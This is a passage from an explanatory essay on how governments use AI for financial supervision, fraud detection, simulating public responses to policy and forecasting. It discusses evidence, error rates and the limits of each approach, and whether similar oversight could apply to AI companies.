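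In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the trade association of US securities firms, blames the overruns on how the exchanges and FINRA govern the system. It wants the SEC to fund the system from its own budget, which would spare SIFMA's members the cost of a system that monitors them. Atkins seems inclined to agree that the SEC should take control. Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*, reports that the SEC is set to rescind the 2012 rule and is evaluating whether it has the resources to take over.

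Even a complete CAT would have missed part of the flash crash, because it doesn't cover stock-index futures. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded those futures, with pushing prices down that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel.

### Software that reads what banks write

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area together with national authorities, and much of its evidence is text, such as inspection reports and board papers. An ECB official quoted by PostTrade 360 said that by 2024 it had developed 14 applications and platforms in three years, with more than 3,500 users. One, Athena, translates and analyses supervisory documents, and another, Navi, draws diagrams of who owns whom. Finadium's *ECB unveils suptech strategy for SSM digitalization* mentions a tool that reads thousands of "fit and proper" applications, which banks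 file so that supervisors can judge whether new directors are suitable.

The ECB has begun to add language models to its supervisory tools. Users at first needed some programming knowledge to search Agora, its single store of supervisory data, but the consultancy iason describes a version that accepts questions in ordinary language. iason also lists Delphi, which looks for early signs of trouble in market data and social media.

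Like the claims software at Veterans Affairs, these tools mostly find information. The ECB has published the number of tools and users, but it would be more useful to know whether supervisors spotted weak banks sooner. That is hard to measure because a bank that corrects its problems in time does not fail.

Some authorities report time savings. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global, describe a tool at CONSOB, the Italian securities regulator, that looks for misleading environmental claims in green bond documents and cut the analysis from four hours to ten minutes. They also describe an unnamed central bank that uses an AI agent to identify the main risks at a supervised firm and suggest next steps, which cut a review from a week to less than a day. They give no error rate for either tool, and several of the contributors work for a company that runs a platform for such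 tools, so they have an interest in reporting successes.

### How many supervisors use AI

Estimates of the share of financial supervisors using AI range from 2 per cent to about three quarters, depending on what counts as use. In the State of SupTech Report 2025, from the Cambridge SupTech Lab and a partner company, only 2 per cent of 148 supervisors had generative AI in sustained use, while 16 per cent had pilots and another 16 per cent limited deployment. In the BIS paper, five of 76 authorities (6.6 per cent) had deployed AI tools of any kind, and the share rises to 41 per cent if early exploration is included. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* found that about three quarters of 35 institutions used some AI in 2026, up from 24 per cent a year before. Summarising was the most common use, so a supervisor who condenses reports with a chatbot probably counts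 as a user in that survey.

Financial firms are ahead of their regulators in adopting AI. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the University of Cambridge with the BIS and other bodies, puts 40 per cent of firms and 20 per cent of regulators at an advanced stage of adoption. Old computer systems and a shortage of skilled staff hold supervisors back, as they do other government agencies.

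According to CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, 62 per cent of surveyed authorities with suptech in emerging and developing economies said it had improved their ability to detect and reduce risks. But 63 per cent of the regulators in the Cambridge survey found the value of AI hard to measure, so such answers are weak evidence. Gambacorta and colleagues cite research showing that inspections and enforcement make banks safer, but their own study counts tools, so it can't show whether software adds to that effect. They find that authorities have deployed the most tools for overseeing the soundness of banks, and far fewer for cyber threats, digital assets and climate risk, the newer dangers on which governments most need to speed up.

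### Too many alarms

A fast detector can still overwhelm the people who act on its warnings. The agency that runs Medicare, with its 500 fraud investigators for up to five million claims a day, is an example. If N is the number of claims, r the share that are fraudulent, d the share of frauds that the detector catches and f the share of honest claims that it flags by mistake, then

alerts = N × [r × d + (1 − r) × f]

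The agency's real rates are not public, so the rates here are illustrative. If 1 per cent of claims are fraudulent, and the detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest claims, it raises 144,000 alerts a day, or 288 for each investigator. The table compares this detector with two better ones.

| Detector | Frauds flagged | Honest claims flagged | Alerts per investigator |
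|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, 2% false positives | 45,000 | 99,000 | 288 |
| Catches 90%, 0.2% false positives | 45,000 | 9,900 | 110 |
| Perfect | 50,000 | 0 | 100 |

The detector in the top row flags only one honest claim in 50, but there are so many honest claims that these false alerts outnumber all the frauds and make up more than two thirds of the alerts. If each investigator can examine ten cases a day, the whole staff can examine 5,000 of the 144,000 alerts, or 3.5 per cent. Better software would solve only part of the problem, since even a perfect detector would give each investigator 100 frauds a day.

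Ranking the alerts therefore matters as much as detecting fraud. If the 144,000 alerts came from 3,000 clinics and suppliers, grouping them by business would leave each investigator with six businesses to examine, and the agency could start with the largest sums. In its "fraud war room", lawyers, investigators and staff of the inspector general's office spend hours together on the riskiest cases the models find. According to FedTech, the agency claims that the war room saved nearly $2 billion in its first year.

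It could also let software refuse every flagged claim. At the illustrative rates, it would reject 99,000 honest claims a day, and the burden of proof would fall on doctors and patients, as it did on Robodebt's targets.

### Firms that learn the detector

These calculations treat fraud as fixed, but people change their behaviour once they know what attracts attention. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers with $45,000 to hide deposit $9,000 five times. Congress made such splitting an offence in itself in 1986, and banks now look for it, which can lead them to flag a shopkeeper whose honest takings are just under the limit.

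A regulator may not notice that evasion is succeeding. If fraudsters learn to avoid the Medicare detector so well that it catches 45 per cent of frauds instead of 90, the number of alerts falls only from 144,000 to 121,500, because most alerts are false. Managers might welcome the lighter load. Retraining the detector on past cases may not help, since the agency has records only of the frauds it caught.

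Random checks are a good defence because fraudsters can't avoid them by studying the detection software, although a well-forged claim may still fool the investigator. If 500 investigators each examined one randomly chosen claim a day, the agency would have 50,000 results after 100 days. If 1 per cent of claims were fraudulent, the checks would cover about 500 frauds, enough to estimate the fraud rate to within about a tenth of its true value. The agency could also see how many of those frauds its detector had missed.

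Firms can also adapt to a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned the exhaust only during the test. Scientists discovered this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

### Could regulators watch AI companies this way?

Financial supervisors could automate because the law already required firms to submit data in set formats and defined the offences, and examiners were trained to recognise them. AI regulators have only some of these advantages in late 2026.

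Governments have made the most progress on legal powers over AI companies. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models and, since August 2026, impose fines. California requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents. Brokers, however, have to report every order, and no AI company sends a government a comparable continuous stream of records.

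Common formats for data on firms' use of AI are further off. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) covers 28 financial authorities. Most collect some data on AI use by the firms they supervise, usually through voluntary surveys, but they don't agree on a definition of AI. In the larger Cambridge survey, only 24 per cent of authorities collected such data and 43 per cent had no plans to start within two years, according to Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). In May 2026 the international body of securities regulators published a toolkit in which it asks financial firms for inventories of their AI systems and logs of those systems' decisions, XBRL International reports. Governments could sensibly start by collecting similar records from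 AI companies.

There is no long record of past offences by AI companies for software to learn from. The events that worry regulators most are also very rare, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem. If one record in a million showed a real danger and the detector wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the others, staff would face about 20,000 false alarms for every real danger.

Trained examiners are scarce even in finance. More than half of the 148 supervisors in the State of SupTech Report said they could not adequately assess AI tools. The Cambridge survey recommends that regulators adopt AI agents to match the systems they oversee. Agents could shorten the queue of alerts, but someone would still have to judge whether they were right to dismiss an alert.

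AI regulators have one advantage because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. US bank regulators station examiners permanently at the largest banks, and an AI regulator could do the same at these companies, using software mainly for logs too long for people to read.

However, those logs would come from the company itself. An exchange's record of a trade can expose a broker who misreports it, but often only the AI company has a record of how it trained a model or what the model did in testing. If the company rents its computers, the cloud provider's records could show how much computing power it used, though not what for.

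## Simulating how people will respond to a policy

A tax model can calculate what a reform would cost if people don't change their behavior, but officials must estimate separately how people will react. They can run a survey or a trial, which often takes months. Some researchers and companies now ask language models to answer in people's place, which takes hours.

Suppose a health ministry wants to tax sugary drinks at 20 cents a litre and spend the money on clinics. It needs to know how many people would support the tax and how much the tax would reduce consumption of sugary drinks.

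### Surveys, societies and twins

The simplest method is a survey answered by a language model, which researchers call a "silicon sample". *Tastes without distinction* (2026) follows the usual steps. The researchers turn the characteristics of each respondent to a real survey into a persona, such as a 46-year-old nurse who lives in a small town. They tell the model to adopt the persona and answer the survey's questions, usually collecting several answers for each real respondent. The simulated people do not interact with one another. The researchers then add up the answers and compare the totals with those from the real survey.

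In an agent simulation, each person is represented by a language model with a memory, which observes what other agents do, makes plans and talks to its neighbours. *Generative Agents* (2023) put such agents in a virtual town called Smallville, checked whether news spread among them, and asked 100 people to compare the agents' interview answers for believability. In a simulation of a drinks tax, one agent might tell another that the shops across the border are cheaper. The ministry's result would be the total number of litres bought by the end of the run, which would depend on a long chain of such conversations.

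A societal digital twin is a model of a particular population that its operators keep updating with real data. They create simulated individuals who match census, tax or survey records, run the model on a past period, and adjust it if the results differ from what happened. Then they change the policy in the model and run it forward, correcting it as new data arrive. *LLM-Powered Social Digital Twins* (Gupta and Sheikh, 2026) proposes a framework in which language models generate the individuals' behaviour.

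The digital twins that governments already use mostly represent traffic, buildings and water. Hindustan Times' *Feels like home* reports that more than 500 cities have one, and that Singapore's has covered the whole country since 2017. Mumbai and Chennai use theirs to predict monsoon floods, but both still flood badly because their drainage has not improved.

Researchers also use "digital twin" for a model of one person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines it as a model that is built from a person's real answers and is meant to answer new questions as that person would. A thousand such twins make a better-informed silicon sample, but not a societal digital twin, because they aren't updated with data on what the population does next.

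### What "85 per cent accurate" means

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans chosen to resemble the population. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model each person's full transcript, told it to imitate that person, and asked it 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes.

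The participants answered the same questions as the model, then answered them again two weeks later. The model matched a participant's first answers 68.85 per cent of the time, and the participants matched their own 81.25 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.85. *AI use needs a cautionary pause*, a commentary by Pereira and Xing, two researchers in Singapore, describes this as 85 per cent accuracy, but the model got almost a third of the answers wrong.

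A 2026 revision of the paper, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, adds that guessing the most common answer for everybody would be right 59.3 per cent of the time. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency each method closes.

| What the prediction uses | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
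| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person, two weeks earlier | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

A normalised accuracy of 0.75 therefore requires no knowledge of the individual. Personas built from a few demographic facts, the cheapest kind, are hardly more accurate than the guess. The interviews help a great deal, partly because they contain the answers to about one question in ten and give the model evidence for inferring the answers to about four more in ten.

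### Predicting what a policy changes

A ministry usually cares more about the difference a policy makes than about one person's opinion. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether a model could predict such differences in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in Nature in 2026. They collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In a typical experiment, some people read a message and others don't, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' answers. GPT-4 simulated the people in both groups.

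The model's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, even for studies that were not public when its training ended, and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. They were also about twice as large as the real effects, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who commented on the study. If the model predicts that one message will raise support for the drinks tax by 10 points and another by 4, the first probably works better, but the real gains may be 5 and 2 points.

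Other tests cover behaviour as well as answers. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 per cent accuracy in predicting the results of 276 field experiments, with weaker results on ethnicity and social norms. *The AI interviewer* describes a repetition of 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Ministers often have to defend such differences, as when a tax deters poor households more than rich ones.

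Governments may not need to simulate people to predict how they will respond to a policy. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked models to predict the results of economic studies directly from their published plans. She used only studies whose findings appeared after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a guess based on the average effect in the other papers. If people's monthly consumption of sugary drinks has a standard deviation of 10 litres, an error of 0.053 is about half a litre. That is impressive, but a modest tax might not change average consumption by much more than that.

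### Twins tested on new questions

The largest test of individual twins uses a public dataset described in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025). It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions about their personalities, finances, reasoning and much else. Each person spent almost two and a half hours answering. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*) invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and put the same questions to their twins.

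The twins scored 0.748 on a scale where 1 means identical answers. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers, which measures how well the twins capture who favours something more than others do, averaged only 0.20. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

Peng and colleagues also compared averages, which matter more to a government. The twins' average answer differed from the real one by about 0.35 standard deviations. The average from a random poll of n people is typically off by about 1/√n standard deviations, so 0.35 is about what a poll of eight people would produce (1 / 0.35² ≈ 8). Peng and colleagues round this to ten, few enough for a ministry to poll by phone in an afternoon.

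The revised study by Park and colleagues is more encouraging. It reproduced Peng's finding that simulated individuals resemble the generic model more than the real person, but only for personas built from demographic facts. Simulations built from both interview and survey answers agreed with the real person 73 per cent of the time and with the generic model 64 per cent. A likely reason is that Park's questions covered subjects close to those in the interviews, while Peng's covered new ones. Predicting how people will respond to a policy that a government has never tried is closer to Peng's test.

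### A public with too little disagreement

Simulated people's answers vary too little. In Peng's studies, the twins' answers varied less than real people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. This can happen even when each prediction is sensible. If 60 per cent of rural pensioners oppose the drinks tax, a model that always picks the most likely answer will be right about most of them, but it will predict that all of them oppose the tax.

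Simulations also understate variation within groups. The simulated publics in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) were more polarised than real Americans and less varied within each party, and adding random noise to the answers didn't help. Peng's twins were closer to personas given only demographic facts than to the people they imitated, and were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites earlier work in Singapore in which simulated answers were most accurate for personas who were young, male, Chinese and Christian. A simulation is therefore likely to reduce a minority's views to a stereotype or lose them in the average.

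Models also change their answers with the order and labels of the options, according to evidence cited in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026). People do too, but with a model, a ministry can keep altering the prompt at almost no cost until it gets a result it likes, without anyone outside noticing.

Adding more agents does not solve these problems. *Persona Simulation Scales to 500 Million Households* (Voss, 2026), a news report, describes a University of Hong Kong system that simulated the finances of 12 million agents over 24 months in under four hours. With that many independent answers, the random error in a percentage is about 0.01 percentage points. But if the model makes every agent slightly too rational, all 12 million share the mistake. The system also chose correctly in 74.55 per cent of a set of past financial decisions. This is useful evidence that it can simulate single choices,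 but much weaker evidence that it can forecast an economy over two years.

AI can simulate survey answers slightly more accurately than ordinary statistics. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a model that runs on a laptop and needs no interviews. On survey questions it had not seen, about 4.5 per cent of its simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.1 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6 per cent for simply using the national result. On a separate test with new questions, Anthropic's general-purpose models did better than the specialised one.

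Public responses are harder to simulate for events that happen after the model's training data ends. Officials can describe a new event in the prompt, but the model still has to infer the public's reaction from how people responded to older ones. Bickley expects simulations to be least reliable on emerging issues and for communities that are poorly represented online. If AI causes sudden job losses in an occupation that used to feel safe, old surveys of those workers may be a poor guide just when a government would most want a quick answer.

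### Supporting a tax and paying it

The ministry's two questions need different evidence. Support for the tax is an opinion, so a survey of real people can check the simulated answer directly. Peng's twins were more willing than real people to pay taxes to improve healthcare, so a simulated survey would probably overstate support for a tax that pays for clinics.

How much less people will drink is a question about behaviour. Suppose the country buys 100 million litres a month, so that the tax would raise 20 million if purchases didn't change. The simulated shoppers cut their purchases by 30 per cent, which lowers revenue to 14 million. If the true response is half as large, the tax raises 17 million and reduces drinking by only half as much as expected. But the factor of two comes from survey experiments, and the right correction for shopping could be quite different. Sales figures from a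 city that already has such a tax would be a better basis for the correction. Officials could then put the corrected response into an ordinary microsimulation.

Park and colleagues found that people's stated views did little to help predict their behaviour in five economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations of the participants were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, about the same as guessing the average choice for everybody (0.28). People's own choices differed by 0.21 on average when they played again two weeks later. Basing the simulations on two-hour interviews did not reduce the error, which arose partly because the simulated players stuck too closely to the choice that earned most.

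Some shoppers won't notice an extra 20 cents, and others will keep buying out of habit. Blaze Media's *Harvard researchers just found out the dark truth* (2026) describes MatrAIx, a system with 8.3 billion simulated people, in which 61 per cent of a million personas would still buy a 12-pack of Coca-Cola after a $2 price increase. The agents expressed or suppressed their assigned traits correctly 91.5 per cent of the time, but this shows only that they follow instructions, so the 61 per cent figure is of little use until somebody compares it with actual sales.

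### A rehearsal in Singapore

GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* describes Echo, a tool the government technology agency built for Singapore's officials. An officer pastes in a draft announcement, and AI personas based on transcripts of real focus groups respond to it. The agency gives a British poster from January 2021 as an example of the mistakes it hopes to catch. The poster, which told people to stay at home during the pandemic, showed women teaching, cleaning and looking after children while the only man sat on a sofa. The British government withdrew it within days.

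In one test, the team gave Echo a sample announcement of a S$2 billion scheme to pay part of lower-paid workers' wage increases for three years. A persona representing small-business owners objected to the cost and paperwork. Another, the "critical intellectual", asked what would change once the funding ended. Officials can answer the first objection by explaining the scheme more clearly, but the second concerns the policy itself.

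GovTech calls the output "hypotheses, not conclusions". That is about right, since the personas' answers are not yet evidence of what Singaporeans would have said. Simulation could still save useful time. Organising and analysing focus groups can take months, so agencies can't test every draft on real people. Trying a draft on personas first lets them use focus groups for the questions they can't answer themselves.

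*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) used simulated answers to test a questionnaire on disaster preparedness and kept them out of the final data. Similar uses seem reasonable elsewhere. The drinks ministry could simulate responses to 20 versions of its leaflet and run a real trial of the best three. It could also test its simulator on an earlier tax whose results came out after the model's training ended. It shouldn't publish a simulated level of support or put an unchecked simulated response into a budget. Gallup, the polling company, has a similar rule against using simulated responses for its published population estimates.

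### Will anybody still ask the public?

Consultation is slow and often unpleasant for officials, so they will be tempted to use simulations instead. Artificial Societies, a company that sells simulated audiences, advertises that clients can test a confidential policy position without exposing it to any real participant. Budget secrecy can be a legitimate reason to want this, but a department that has already tested a policy privately on a simulated public may treat the real consultation as a formality. Simulated opinion can also be mistaken for real opinion. According to Pereira and Xing, the news site Axios reported findings in March 2026 on trust in doctors and nurses that turned out to be simulations by the start-up Aaru.

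People also give governments information that a model can't supply. A bottling company knows how long it would need to change its recipe, and a shopkeeper near the border knows how many customers already cross it. Simulated comments may also contain too few objections, as they did in the DOCKETBench test, where models commented on US rules.

Defenders of these tools mostly propose them as preparation for consulting the public. Pereira and Xing think AI could help officials notice recurring concerns sooner, but not replace exercises such as Forward SG, which involved more than 200,000 Singaporeans. GovTech wants to use the tools to improve focus groups, not to hold fewer of them. Whether the tools serve this purpose depends on how officials respond to awkward answers. For example, the simulated "critical intellectual" might ask what happens to a policy after three years. If officials only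 reword the announcement until the persona stops asking, the public will still face that question when the money runs out.

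## AI forecasts and early warning in government decisions

Governments also have to deal with events that their own policies don't cause, such as an epidemic or a war abroad. An early warning can help a slow institution make up for some of its delay by starting sooner. Forecasters give probabilities for specific questions whose answers will be clear by a certain date. In the summer of 2026, for example, competitors on the forecasting website Metaculus estimated the probability that a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship MV Hondius.

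Horizon scanning means looking for developments that nobody has asked about yet. Before anyone could write the hantavirus question, somebody had to notice the outbreak. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, a unit in the prime minister's office, scans for "emergent signals", which are recent and often small or local events that hint at a larger change. Its *Honing Our Edge* gives examples that include US states banning cloud seeding because of conspiracy theories. Scanning is much harder to score than forecasting, because researchers can check forecasts once the answers are known, but nobody has a complete list of what the scanners should have noticed.

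### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, defines as the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a port strike 90 per cent, a border closure 20 per cent and the defeat of a bill 70 per cent, and only the strike happens. The squared gaps between p and o are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.49, so the Brier score, their average, is 0.18. A lower score is better, and somebody who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

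ForecastBench, the best-known test of AI forecasters, now reports an index equal to 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. Perfect forecasts score 100, and always forecasting 50% scores 50. Most of the forecasters covered in the news score between 60 and 70.

### AI against the best human forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' predictions for years and found that they were barely better than chance. He later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did much better. He is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench to compare AI systems with superforecasters.

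Testers have to make sure that a model hasn't already seen the answers. *ForecastBench* (2024) uses only questions that are still open when the forecasts are made. Other tests use settled questions and try to hide the outcomes from the system. The claim that AIA Forecaster matches superforecasters rests partly on settled questions from 2024. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's tests, cautions against trusting such results because information about the outcome often leaks in.

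In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026, then announced in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems probably had. The leading system, Cassi AI's, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) reports that by the autumn the best AI scored 68.8 on the index and superforecasters 68.9. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61.

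The human score comes from 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of questions that the superforecasters never saw. It admits that this adjustment gets less reliable over time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes this problem, and its objection is sound, although the company sells superforecasters' work.

Another weakness is that half of the test's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The AI systems can see the market price, so a system could do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had reliably beaten the price it was given. A ministry with a question of its own usually has no market price to copy, so results on the other questions, which ask about published data such as economic statistics, are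 more relevant to it. On those questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in July, but such questions favour a machine that can look up a great deal of data.

In Metaculus's tournament from January to April 2026, AI bots answered the same 99 questions at the same time as a team of ten professional forecasters. The bot team's average score was −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy, with a margin of error from −4.87 to 2.37. In the same contest a year earlier, the bots had scored −20.03. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot on total points. The bots had shown no clear improvement over the previous four tournaments, so this sudden jump needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

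AIs have since done well in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament that runs each season and is open to everybody. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in spring 2026 people came first and second and an AI third. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Luck affects the results because a cup has only about fifty questions, and the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best.

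Judging by these tests, the best AI systems are likely about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions that settle within a few months. They are also far cheaper. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while an AI forecast from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

### Where AI forecasters are unproven

Officials often want to know what will happen if they take a particular action. AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Nobody has yet measured how much newer systems have improved.

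Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a government orders evacuations only before the worst floods. More people will then die in floods with an evacuation order than in floods without one, and a good forecaster will predict this. A minister might conclude that evacuations kill people. The minister needs a causal forecast, which compares the same flood with and without the order. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so the institute's researchers are testing AI on a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved game and change one thing.

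Forecasts of AI progress itself are also weak, which is a problem for governments that want help with AI-driven change. Astral Codex Ten writes that human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, within the year. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little. Metaculus's standard instructions to its own bots are to favour the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice is sensible in ordinary years but would be poor in an intelligence explosion. Some experts reply that the forecasters' mistakes all come from one underestimate of AI, so they may count as a single piece of bad luck.

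AI forecasts over many years can't yet be scored because the systems are too new. Even forecasts in the Metaculus Cup reach only four months ahead. For distant questions, governments still mostly write scenarios without saying which is likely. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaces a set of scenarios that British officials wrote in 2023 and published in April 2025.

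### When a forecast should change a decision

Suppose a health ministry can spend 10 million on preparing hospitals for an outbreak, and doing so would avoid a loss of 200 million if the outbreak came. If the probability of an outbreak is p, preparing saves p × 200 million on average. It is worth the cost C if p is higher than C divided by the avoided loss L:

p > C / L = 10 / 200 = 5 per cent

A forecast that rises from 4 to 6 per cent should change the decision, since preparing then saves 12 million on average and costs 10 million. A rise from 1 to 3 per cent triples the risk but should not change the decision, because preparing would still save only 6 million on average. If the preparations prevented only half the loss, the threshold for preparing would rise from 5 to 10 per cent.

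A ministry that follows this rule will often seem to have prepared needlessly. When the forecast probability of an outbreak is 6 per cent, no outbreak will come 94 times out of 100, but preparing will still have been the right decision. Forecasts also have to arrive early enough to act on. If hospitals need 200 days to prepare, even an excellent forecast 60 days ahead comes too late.

Forecasting tests provide little evidence of whether a system is accurate enough for such decisions. If the true probability is q, a forecaster who says p adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier score. Saying 4 per cent when the truth is 6 adds 0.0004, a fiftieth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. So a system could match superforecasters on average and still put many rare disasters on the wrong side of the threshold. To check whether its 4 per cent forecasts should be 6, a government would need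 about 500 comparable cases. It might find that many in the records for earthquakes or floods, but not for wars between nuclear powers.

### What became of government forecasting

From 2010 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid teams of researchers to compete at combining many people's forecasts. The winning team, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, trained its forecasters, put them in groups and gave more weight to the best forecasters' predictions. The intelligence services also ran a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded in points. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports with the market's forecasts on the same questions. The reports expressed probabilities in words, so other analysts first had to translate the phrases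 into percentages.

The US intelligence community's prediction market was more accurate than analysts' reports, but analysts hardly used it. It received about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited it, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). The National Intelligence Council took over the market, then returned it to IARPA, whose leaders thought a research agency should not run a finished system. The market's funding ran out in 2020. The council had another pilot on the way by 2022, according to Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. A separate public forecasting programme, which ended up at RAND, collected 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people before it closed, according to RAND's archived site.

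Britain opened an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies who logged on each morning to forecast, for example, whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date. By 2023 the platform had 2,000 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries, and was comparing answers with the American programme, then called INFER (INFER, 2023). Perry World House counts Cosmic Bazaar as a success. Unlike the American market, it belonged to an office whose job was intelligence assessment. But the published figures count participants and don't show whether any decision changed.

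Singapore concentrated on horizon scanning. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, it set up the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme, whose software let officials in different agencies share information about possible threats. *Whole-of government integrated risk management in Singapore* (Ng, 2013), a set of slides by an official at the Centre for Strategic Futures, describes scenario planning as part of the government's annual planning and budget cycle. That gives ministries a regular reason to read the results, an advantage American analysts never had. It is still hard to show that scanning led to a better decision, for the same reason that scanning is hard to score.

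Agencies have started to use AI forecasts, mostly about conflict. UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use CAST, a model that predicts political violence up to six months ahead, according to The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*. The UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service use another, VIEWS, and a German military university is building one for the defence ministry. These models are trained on records of past violence and are not language models. Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme finds three of the public models useful once fighting has begun, but thinks none can reliably predict a new conflict, which is the warning governments most need.

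General AI forecasters are newer to government. The British start-up Mantic has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, which does not describe the work. RAND finished its own system in February 2026 and tried it on Iran at The Economist's request. It gave a 20 per cent chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. The system had no classified intelligence, and nobody vetted the forecast as they would one for an agency. Another RAND publication, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), recommends that analysts use forecasting alongside their existing methods, not in place of them.

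### Why officials ignore good forecasts

Samotin and colleagues asked 25 American national security officials what would have made the forecasting programmes last. Sixty per cent mentioned bureaucratic politics, 56 per cent mentioned decision-makers' lack of interest, and 48 per cent mentioned doubts about the forecasts' quality. Some feared that numerical forecasts would make their mistakes easy to count. An analyst who had ignored the platforms said, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all."

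One official argued that most big foreign policy choices don't depend on whether a risk is 20 or 40 per cent. This is often true under the cost-loss rule. If the threshold for action is 5 per cent, the government should act at either probability. But officials can't know this without working out the threshold, so forecasters might do better to ask about costs before estimating probabilities.

AI could help with the lack of interest in forecasts. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, argues that a single probability is of little use to people who need to know why something is likely and what would change it. An AI forecaster can answer those questions in minutes. AI is less likely to help with office politics. Several officials thought the programmes needed a powerful sponsor, and 60 per cent favoured requiring analysts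 to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Others expected analysts to treat this as a formality.

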